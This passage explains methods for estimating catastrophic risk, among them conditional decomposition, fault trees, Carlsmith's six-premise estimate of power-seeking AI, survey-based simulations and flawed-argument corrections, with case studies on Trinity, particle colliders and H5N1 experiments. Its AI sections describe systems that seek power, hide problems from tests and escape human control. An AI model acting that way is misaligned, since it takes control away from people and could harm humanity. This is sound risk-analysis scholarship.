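All these methods assume that the process behind past harm will continue in some recognisable form. Clauset's results partly support this assumption. The statistics of war look steady from 1823 to 2003, although armies went from muskets to nuclear missiles and the world population grew several times over. He calls this steadiness a profound mystery and suggests it may be partly a coincidence, in which wars became rarer in Europe while becoming more common elsewhere.

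That steadiness comes almost entirely from wars that killed a small share of humanity. A new technology can change how large a war can get without changing how often those smaller wars happen. Cirillo and Taleb observe that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but could not have reached Australia, while people today can destroy the whole human population. A statistician in 1940 with perfect records of every bombing raid could not have used them to estimate the danger of nuclear war, because no raid had involved a nuclear weapon.

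A small change in a pathogen can turn outbreaks that die out into a large epidemic. Epidemiologists describe a pathogen by the number of people that each case infects on average. If the number is 0.9, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches about ten people on average and then dies out. A laboratory could record hundreds of such small outbreaks. If someone then altered the pathogen so that each case infected 1.1 people, a single outbreak could, in the simplest models, spread to nearly a fifth of a population with no immunity. No one could have told from the earlier death tolls whether the pathogen was just below the threshold of one infection per case or could never cross it.

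The record of AI accidents has the same weakness, since its small death toll comes from systems that could not have killed billions of people whatever they did. If developers keep making AI systems more capable, we would expect to see a flat trend in harm whether advanced AI is safe or becomes dangerous only after it can evade human control.

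## Can the risk be calculated by breaking a scenario into steps?

When there are no past cases to count, analysts can describe how a catastrophe might happen, divide that scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each. They hope the narrower questions will be easier to answer than the overall one. For example, some evidence exists on whether companies want AI that makes its own plans, and on how often safety tests miss dangerous behaviour.

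### What to multiply and what to add

Suppose a catastrophe requires A, B and C all to happen. The probability of all three is

*P*(A, B and C) = *P*(A) × *P*(B | A) × *P*(C | A and B)

where the vertical bar means "given that". This is conditional decomposition. The rule needs no assumption that the steps are independent, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out, because the conditional probabilities already include any connection between them.

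Leaving out the conditions can make the answer badly wrong. A laboratory might have two alarms, each out of order on 1 day in 100. Multiplying those two figures gives an estimate that both are out on 1 day in 10,000. But if half of each alarm's failures come from power cuts that disable both, then when one is out, the other has about a 1 in 2 chance of being out too. Both are then out on about 1 day in 200, fifty times as often as estimated.

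Probabilities are added when a disaster can happen in more than one way. For two routes, the rule is *P*(A or B) = *P*(A) + *P*(B) − *P*(A and B), where the subtraction corrects for double-counting the cases in which both A and B occur.

Engineers combine the two rules in a fault tree, which starts with a disaster and works backwards through its possible causes. An "AND gate" joins failures that must all happen, and an "OR gate" joins alternatives. For example, an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory through an infected worker or through theft. Using invented numbers again, each year there is a 2% chance that a worker catches it and a 30% chance that nobody notices an infection before the worker goes home, so the probability of escape by this route is 0.6%. If theft adds another 0.1%, the total is about 0.7%. The tree also shows where safeguards would help most. Catching half of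 the missed infections would lower the total by 0.3 percentage points, three times as much as preventing every theft.

An event tree runs forwards from an initial failure to its possible consequences. If 1 in 20 escapes led to a global epidemic, the yearly chance of an epidemic from this laboratory would be 0.035%. Further branches could cover the number of deaths and whether civilisation recovers.

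Sienicki and Sienicki set out the same accounting for AI:

*P*(E) = *P*(C) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(E without C)

Here E is an existential catastrophe, C is a civilisation-scale disaster involving AI, and *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids any permanent loss if C happens. The last term covers existential catastrophes that happen without C. For example, people might hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they gradually and permanently lose control of their future. If C has a probability of 10%, *Q* is 90% and the last term is 2%, the total is 3%, but an analyst who considered only catastrophes that follow from C would report 1%.

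Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging a safety measure by *Q* alone. Suppose the 10% chance of disaster consists of a 9% chance of one that humanity would recover from and a 1% chance of one it would not. A measure that cuts these to 3% and 0.75% reduces the existential risk, but it doubles *Q*, the chance that a disaster is permanent if one happens, from 10% to 20%, because it mostly prevents the milder disasters.

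### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this sort for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also plan how to achieve objectives and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith worries that such a system would seek power because power is useful for almost any objective, including one its designers never intended.

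He divided the scenario into six premises that would all have to come true by 2070, and gave each a credence assuming the earlier ones hold. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from his figures.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Chance that everything so far is true | Chance that the scenario stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35% |
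| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
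| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. Carlsmith's 65% credence in a trillion dollars of damage is conditional on people having strong reasons to build these systems and on safe ones being much harder to build. The overall probability of reaching that point and then suffering the damage is 13.5%.

The 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems lowers the total considerably. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers select systems for how they behave in training and do not directly control their objectives. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it meets. He thought that penalising power-seeking heavily during training might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many of the remaining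 problems unless a system hid them.

He was also unsure that a very costly failure would grow into a total loss of control. A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and governments would have strong reasons to act after damage on that scale. But he was pessimistic about international coordination and expected the less careful developers to put pressure on the rest.

Carlsmith described his figures as unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and using low and high values for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He did not publish new values for the premises, but the change must have involved more than faster progress in AI, because the product would be only 9.9% if the first two premises were certain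 and the others unchanged. Both estimates are one careful analyst's views from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Do more steps push the answer down?

People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who cautiously gives every step 80% will calculate a probability for the whole scenario of 51% with three steps, 26% with six and 7% with twelve, even if all three versions describe the same scenario. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this kind of error the "multiple stage fallacy".

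When people estimate the probability of a later step, they may also fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, then the tests missed something important and the early warnings did not lead to an adequate response. The chance of losing control altogether should be higher in that world than it looks from today. An analyst who doesn't make this adjustment treats the steps as more independent than they are, and the product of their probabilities will be too low.

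Carlsmith raised both problems himself. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also reworded the premises to describe avoiding catastrophe. He admitted that neither check is strong, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. His better reply is that using fewer steps can cause the opposite error. Some outcomes require many things to happen, and a person who guesses the final probability directly may overlook how many.

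*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, reports a survey of 42 people interested in the subject. They estimated the probability of each step in a scenario based on Carlsmith's, as well as the probability of the final outcome directly. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gave 18.7%, while the average direct answer was 23.2%. For the 14 respondents who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Multiplying the steps therefore gave an estimate about a fifth to a quarter lower, which fits the objection, but the difference is small compared with Carlsmith's own range of 1% to 40%. Some of the gap may also come from routes to catastrophe that the steps leave out.

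Carlsmith accepts that his premises omit some routes to catastrophe. Someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives he describes, or a less sophisticated system might seek power. He therefore calls his estimate a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and suggests adding a percentage point or two. Even the higher figure excludes catastrophes caused by people who use obedient AI systems to seize power, as well as AI failures that involve no power-seeking. His 5% also covers a shorter period than Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, so the two are not directly comparable.

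Other critics think this structure is backwards. They think catastrophe is the default and humanity survives only if many things go right. If survival requires six successes, each with a probability of 80% given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. If catastrophe instead requires six steps with the same probabilities, its chance is only 26%. Calculation alone can't show which description is better. That depends on factual questions, such as whether ordinary training tends to produce safe systems and whether people could correct an early failure.

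### Giving each step a range

A single figure for each step does not show how unsure people are about it, so *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* uses the whole spread of survey answers. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilisations. For each step, a computer makes a separate random pick from the respondents' answers, then multiplies the picked answers together. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of possible risks.

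In more than half of the simulations, the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was below 3%. The essay's best single estimate is 1.6%. This is the risk of a catastrophe at any date, assuming someone builds AI with general human-level abilities, so it isn't a revision of Carlsmith's figure for 2070.

Low answers affect the product of the steps more than high ones do. Six steps at 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them falls to 10%, the product drops to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%. One very low answer can therefore make a scenario unlikely, but a scenario is likely only if every step has a high answer. As a result, most random combinations give a low risk and a few give a very high one.

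The figure of 1.6% also depends on the choice of average. It is the geometric mean of odds, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was about 9.6%.

If the aim is to know how likely the catastrophe is, the ordinary mean is the right choice. Imagine that we are equally likely to live in a world where the risk is 20% and one where it is 0.02%. Out of 10,000 cases like this, about 5,000 would be of each type, and we would expect about 1,001 catastrophes. The probability is therefore about 10%, whereas the geometric mean of odds gives 0.7%. Anyone who accepted bets at 0.7% would lose heavily. (The geometric mean has better support as a way of pooling several people's forecasts, which is a separate problem.)

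The comparison with alien civilisations fails here because the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to the chance that there are any. If a coin toss decided whether our galaxy contained a million civilisations or none, the average would be half a million, but there would still be a 50% chance of none. For AI, the quantity being averaged is already the chance of the event, so its mean is the overall probability.

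The essay puts less weight on the 1.6% than on the distribution. If the risk is probably either very low or very high, finding out which could be very valuable before a government spends heavily on safeguards. The estimates for each step can also show where people disagree. Self-described experts and the full group differed most over whether a misbehaving AI could go on to overpower humanity, with the experts averaging 75.9% and the full group 57.0%. Using the experts' average for that step alone would raise the full group's product from 18.7% to about 25%.

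### When the errors go together

The simulations also assume that a person's answers to different steps are independent. A simple example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose there are six steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If the probabilities vary independently, like coin tosses, their possible products are as follows.

| Steps with a probability of 0.9 | Chance of this combination | Resulting risk of catastrophe |
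|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.66% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% |
| 2 or fewer | 34.4% | 0.008% or less |

The median risk is 0.07%, but the mean is 1.6%, more than twenty times as high. (The match with the essay's figure is a coincidence.) Over half of the mean comes from the 1 case in 64 where all six steps are at 0.9. An analyst would get exactly the same mean by multiplying the steps' average values, since 0.5^6 is 1.6%. So when the steps vary independently, uncertainty about them lowers the median but doesn't change the mean.

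If the six probabilities instead vary together, so that all are 0.9 or all are 0.1, the risk is equally likely to be 53% or one in a million, and the mean is 27%. Every step has the same range and average as before, but the overall probability is 17 times as high.

Even an analyst who carefully conditions each step on the earlier ones can be wrong about all of them for the same reason. Someone who underestimates how hard advanced AI is to control will probably be too optimistic about building safe systems, noticing failures and recovering from them. Mixing different people's answers at random breaks up such patterns by combining an optimist's answer to one step with a pessimist's answer to another, and the result may be a view of the world that nobody holds.

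*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* accepts this as the most serious objection but reports only modest correlations in the survey. A later check kept each respondent's six answers together, which raised the ordinary mean from 9.6% to about 17% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%. The results still showed many low risks and a few high ones. It is unclear how much of the correlation to keep, because some of it may reflect real links between the steps and some may only reflect certain respondents' general pessimism. The spread of opinion in a survey also need not match the real uncertainty about AI, since all the respondents could be wrong in the same direction.

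### Risk assessment borrowed from nuclear power

Engineers use fault trees and event trees as part of a broader method called probabilistic risk assessment. The method became prominent during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and chemical plants. In a nuclear plant, analysts use it to identify the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and to estimate the probability of each. They can often base these estimates on how frequently pumps, valves and power supplies have failed.

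*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method does not transfer easily to AI. Nobody can divide a modern AI system into small parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can change with each round of training, and a capable system may find a way to cause harm that no engineer included in the fault tree. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. A fault tree for a power grid also mostly covers things that break, whereas an AI system could do great harm by pursuing the wrong goal extremely well.

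Their version begins with a system's capabilities, knowledge and access. Assessors trace paths forwards from these features to possible harms, and backwards from harms to the features that would make them possible. One path runs from advanced reasoning to the discovery of a software vulnerability, then to the disruption of critical infrastructure and finally to harm across society. The assessors rate each path's severity and likelihood using broad bands, which may each cover an order of magnitude. They also record their evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them.

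Assessors can use measurements for the early steps, including benchmark scores and the results of "red teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. There is much less evidence about the later steps. Wisakanto and colleagues say that for steps that run through society, assessors most often rely on structured expert judgement, informed by historical comparisons where any exist. Probability bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty multiplies across steps. If each of four conditional steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000.

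SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, has applied similar methods to a narrower problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates the risk from each of a set of attack scenarios without AI. It then uses indicators of risk to estimate how AI changes the factors in each scenario, and combines these estimates in a Bayesian network. Repeated sampling from the network produces a range of results. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), lists Baum and Wisakanto among its advisers and reviewers.

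In a made-up case, criminals make 100 attempts a year, succeed in 5% of them and do $2 million of damage per success, so such a model calculates an expected loss of $10 million a year. If AI raises attempts to 150 and the success rate to 8%, the expected loss rises to $24 million.

Cyberattacks happen often enough for analysts to compare their estimate of the risk without AI with real incidents. Estimating the effect of AI depends much more on judgement. The cybersecurity models take their estimates from human experts and from large language models (LLMs) given the personas of experts. Both groups use the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates with reasons, see what the others have said and then revise their answers.

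*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, explains that simulated experts are of interest because human experts are scarce and expensive, and few understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur. The participants thought it promising that some LLM estimates correlate highly with those of human experts or with known answers, although other research has found LLMs unreliable in certain respects. Agreement with human experts is weak evidence that LLM estimates are accurate when nobody can check the experts' own estimates. LLMs learn from what people write, so they may repeat the same mistakes. Estimates can also correlate perfectly with the true values even if every one is ten times too high.

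Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026) describe separate routes to catastrophe from AI: systems with the wrong objectives, human misuse, failures within organisations and competition between developers. They give each route a formula for a score, based on factors such as the system's capability, its access to the outside world and the weakness of safeguards. The factors have no agreed scale of measurement. They do not assign values to the factors, fit the formulas to data or estimate a probability.

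They state that the scores have "no calibrated mapping" to the probability of catastrophe. One of their example formulas always gives a number between 0 and 1, which a reader could easily mistake for a probability. When the terms inside it add up to zero, it gives exactly one half, however dangerous the system is. Turning such a score into a probability would take a separate model and evidence to support it.

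## What if the calculation itself is wrong?

Some analysts calculate a probability of catastrophe, which can be as low as one in a billion. Taking such a figure at face value assumes that they made no serious mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when a calculated risk is this small, the chance of a mistake can matter far more than the calculated figure.

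### The chance that an argument fails

They write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound. Analysts can only calculate *P*(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if their own argument is sound. The probability that everyone else needs is

*P*(X) = *P*(X | A) × *P*(A) + *P*(X | not A) × *P*(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, to the risk. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Even if the report had claimed that a catastrophe was impossible, the one in a million risk from a possible flaw would remain.

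The correction raises the risk here because the calculated figure is so low that almost any alternative is higher. When the calculated risk is larger, the correction can raise or lower it. Carlsmith, for example, used six premises to estimate a risk of about 5% for a catastrophe from power-seeking AI. A reader might give his reasoning a 50% chance of being sound. If she puts the risk at 1% in the case where it is unsound, her overall estimate falls to 3%. If she puts it at 15% in that case, her estimate rises to 10%.

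Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might also be wrong. If there were a 90% chance that people should use the report's estimate of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that they should use one in a million instead, the overall probability would be about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's estimate.

The weakest part of the method is *P*(X | not A), which somebody has to guess. The table varies only this number and takes the rest from the example.

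| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

In the last row, allowing for error only doubles the original estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so someone who finds a mistake in a proof of safety should go back to what she had reason to believe without the proof. For dropping a pencil, she had reason to believe the risk was negligible. Ord and colleagues point out that nobody knows of any way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as dangerous. The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate when someone has described a possible mechanism and experts rely on the argument to rule it out.

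### Flaws of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To find out whether an asteroid will hit Earth, an astronomer might start from Newton's theory of gravity, build a model using the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved, and then calculate their paths. The theory and model need only be adequate for the purpose. Newton's theory works well enough for asteroids but fails for electrons in an atom. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

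*P*(A) = *P*(theory adequate) × *P*(model adequate | theory adequate) × *P*(calculation correct)

If these chances were 99.9%, 99.5% and 99%, the argument would have about a 1.6% chance of being flawed.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was flawed. From the planet's temperature and the way it conducts heat, he calculated an age between 20 and 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true age. Physicists did not yet know about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside.

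The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 went wrong even though its designers understood the relevant theory. They expected an explosion equivalent to between 4 and 8 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. Their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Ord and colleagues therefore class the test as a failure of the model. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The example is worrying because the designers were leading physicists who knew how much was at stake.

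Calculation errors can be very simple. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another required metric ones.

Ord and colleagues cite retractions as evidence of how often arguments fail. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite studies in which hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, a sample of papers in which roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors, and audits that found mistakes in 88% of spreadsheets.

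These rates measure different things. Most rounding errors do not overturn a conclusion, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. None comes from assessments of global catastrophes, which probably get more checking than ordinary papers. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable starting point, but nobody has shown that it is right for any particular safety report.

### Would the first atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

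In the 1940s, scientists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, considered whether an explosion could set fire to the air. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air until the reaction spread across the planet. The physicist Emil Konopinski demonstrated that this could not happen, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of Trinity, the first nuclear test. Hours before the test in July 1945, his colleague Enrico Fermi was still jokingly taking bets on whether it would destroy the world.

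Konopinski and two colleagues set out the calculation in a 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. They compared the energy the reactions would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out whatever the starting temperature. Reaching the temperatures of concern would also take bombs much larger than any then under consideration.

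The physicist Adrian Kent examined this episode in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), a wider study of such assessments. He finds the 1946 argument convincing but notes that it contains no estimate of the chance that it is wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues, writing after the test had taken place, did mention a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They thought further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

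In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, had told her he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time of the tests, a risk of three in a million amounts to an expected 7,000 deaths.

Kent cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's figure. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had done much of the theoretical work at Los Alamos, about it. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. If Bethe was right, the best-known probability from Trinity was not calculated, and it did not estimate the chance that the physicists had made a mistake.

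Castle Bravo is some evidence about that second probability, since designers at the same laboratory missed an important nuclear process nine years later. But their prediction was wrong by a factor of two to four, and the ignition result could probably have withstood an error of that size because the bombs of the day were so far from causing ignition.

### Particle colliders

In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people feared that smashing particles together at close to the speed of light might destroy the Earth. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Wit Busza and colleagues, examined three ways this could happen. The collisions might create a black hole that swallowed matter, tip empty space into a lower energy state that would spread at the speed of light, or produce a "strangelet",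 a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The review found no reason to delay the collider's opening.

The case for safety relied on theoretical arguments and on evidence from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. They have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. This is good evidence that a disaster at RHIC was unlikely, but much weaker evidence that the risk was tiny. On the review's most cautious assumptions, the Moon had been exposed to about 10,000 times as much danger from strangelets as RHIC would create. If the chance of disaster at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, we would expect one dangerous strangelet in the Moon's history, with a 37% chance (e^−1) of none.

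Busza and colleagues nonetheless described this bound as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent objected, and a new calculation lowered the bound to 1 in 100,000. Kent understands that the American government had authorised the collider based partly on the original version, and he knows of no attempt to get new approval.

A second group, led by Arnon Dar, used the rate at which stars explode to put the risk below 1 in 50 million over RHIC's ten-year life. Kent calculates that with six billion people alive, a risk at that limit would mean an expected 120 deaths, and a risk at Busza's most cautious limit would mean 60,000. These are upper limits, and he stresses that the true risk may well be zero. But he doubts that anyone would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, so he thinks Dar's limit should not have reassured anyone on its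 own.

Ord and colleagues add that Dar's argument has about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, vastly greater than the risk the argument was meant to bound. Kent's own paper also contained a mistake, which doubled Busza's most cautious bound. He corrected it only in 2015, though it did not materially affect his conclusions.

In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had not allowed for the anthropic shadow. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues treat this as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument, and it does show that experts can overlook something basic. But the conclusion still held, and the new limit was lower than Dar's. If Thomas is right that survivors can take the historical record at face value,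 the original argument may not have had this flaw.

### The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), run by the European physics laboratory CERN, reaches higher energies than RHIC, and most of the concern about it involved black holes. Physicists expected any tiny black hole to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed this radiation, and some physicists had proposed using colliders to test whether it exists. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of attempts to stop the LHC in court, recounts that CERN's 2003 safety report relied on evaporation and its 2008 report relied on cosmic rays instead.

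The later report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), still expects black holes to evaporate. Its argument for the case where they do not comes largely from a paper by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which Ord and colleagues praise for having three layers:

- Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay quickly.
- If they do not decay, they should keep any electric charge they have. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth, so the Earth's survival would be evidence that they are harmless.
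- If they are both stable and neutral, some would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway. Any that grew faster would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, and astronomers can see that many of these stars are very old.

The last layer addresses a weakness in the simpler cosmic-ray argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass through the Earth, whereas one made in a head-on collision at the LHC could be slow enough to stay.

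Ord and colleagues still did not think this settled the matter. They supposed that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in return for the LHC's benefits. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk would then have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without a substantive argument.

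They had no argument for a higher number either. *P*(X | not A) is the probability we would assign without the safety case, so it depends on how plausible it was that the LHC would create a stable and dangerous black hole. A physicist who thought this required several unlikely things to be true at once could reasonably put the probability well below 0.15%. The LHC has collided particles since 2009 without disaster, but that hardly helps, because we would expect the same result if the risk had been one in a million.

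### Two estimates for the same influenza experiments

Virologists have altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spreads through the air between ferrets, which they use as a stand-in for humans. They hoped to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. After a public outcry, they agreed in January 2012 to a voluntary pause that lasted about a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In 2014 the American government stopped new funding for such work while it considered the rules. The rules have changed since then.

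Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used accident records to estimate the risk of a laboratory infection causing a pandemic. American laboratories handling dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3 (the second-highest level of containment) in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying this chance by the infection rate gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

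For the death toll, they assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They report a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but their inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million looks like a slip for 20 million, since their expected toll of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year is 0.01% of 20 million. *Gain-of-Function Research*, a later ethical analysis, repeats the 2 million figure.

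Ron Fouchier, who carried out some of the ferret experiments at Erasmus MC in the Netherlands, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He used the same accident records but concluded that an infection would spread beyond his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. The table converts his figures to a yearly rate for his ten workers and compares them with those of Lipsitch and Inglesby.

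| Fouchier's change to the estimate | Basis | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lower starting rate of infection | No viral infections in 70,000 person-years, so he uses a rate below 1 in 70,000 | 14 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | Assumed | 10 times |
| Vaccinated workers | Vaccine about 65% effective | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | About 80% effective | 5 times |
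| Vaccinated and treated workers give off less virus | Assumed, citing earlier studies | 100 times |
| Quarantine | Contacts fall from about 100 to one or none | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not humans | Assumed | 2 times |
| **All together** | | **about 40 million times** |

The two factors of 100 and the assumed factor of 10 account for most of the gap. In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby call the factors for laboratory safeguards and quarantine arbitrary, and estimate that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker only five to eight times less infectious. They also object to the starting rate, because the usual 95% upper limit for an event not seen in *n* trials is 3/*n*, not 1/*n*. Fouchier's 70,000 person-years also include many people who worked with bacteria or in other types of laboratory. Many of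 the workers in the accident records already had vaccines and drugs, so reducing the rate for them again counts their benefits twice.

Their most important objection is that several safeguards can fail together. Drugs, quarantine and the treatment that makes a worker less infectious all depend on someone noticing the exposure. If the three are independent, they reduce the risk by a factor of 5 × 100 × 100 = 50,000. But if one exposure in ten goes unnoticed and none of the three is used in those cases, they reduce it by a factor of only about ten. In three accidents at American government laboratories in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of high-containment rooms because they wrongly believed it was safe. Even perfect safeguards in the original laboratory would not have protected the people who received it.

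Fouchier was right that the first estimate ignored his laboratory's precautions, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed reasons why it might be too high. None of the infections they counted involved a virus, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. But these points can't justify a figure as low as once in 33 billion years. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that Fouchier's argument is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the risk is 0.01% a year, the bottom of his critics' range. The overall risk is then about one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times his upper figure. The 0.01% has some basis in accident records, unlike the corresponding figure in the LHC case.

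The American government later paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for an independent assessment. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) describes it as part of the review that followed the funding pause. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon estimated a yearly chance of between 0.002% and 0.1% that an accident with this research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. That estimate covers the whole country, so the risk from one laboratory would be lower. But at Fouchier's upper figure, more than 600,000 laboratories would be needed to reach even the bottom of Gryphon's range. All these figures are for a pandemic, and the chance of an existential catastrophe would be smaller.

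### Reducing the chance of error

Several independent arguments are better than one, but arguments that share an assumption can all fail if it is wrong. Kent warns that this could apply to RHIC, because the limits based on cosmic rays also depend on theory. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and comparing a model's predictions for smaller, more common disasters with what actually happens.

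People also tend to find the answer they want. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two criticise each other's work over several rounds. Kent wants the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment, and society to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposes to run it. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that people without a personal stake should direct the assessment. Neither they nor Fouchier could meet that standard, because his career depended on the research he was defending and they were publicly campaigning against it.

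Analysts could also estimate how likely their argument is to be flawed, and what the risk would be if it were. Ord and colleagues wanted both estimates before anyone relied on the LHC report alone. If analysts estimated a risk at one in a billion and gave their argument a 1 in 500 chance of a serious flaw, the total risk would stay below two in a billion only if the risk given a flaw was less than about 1 in 2 million. They would then have to defend that number as well.

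## What do experts and forecasters say, and how far can their figures be trusted?

Most of the calculations described so far depend on a number that somebody had to judge, such as the chance that an AI disaster would be permanent or that a safety argument contains a flaw. Several research groups have skipped the calculation and asked people directly for the final probability. Most of these studies concern AI, and the typical answer is about 0.1% in one group of respondents and about 50% in another. Part of the difference comes from whom the researchers asked and how they worded the question.

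### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

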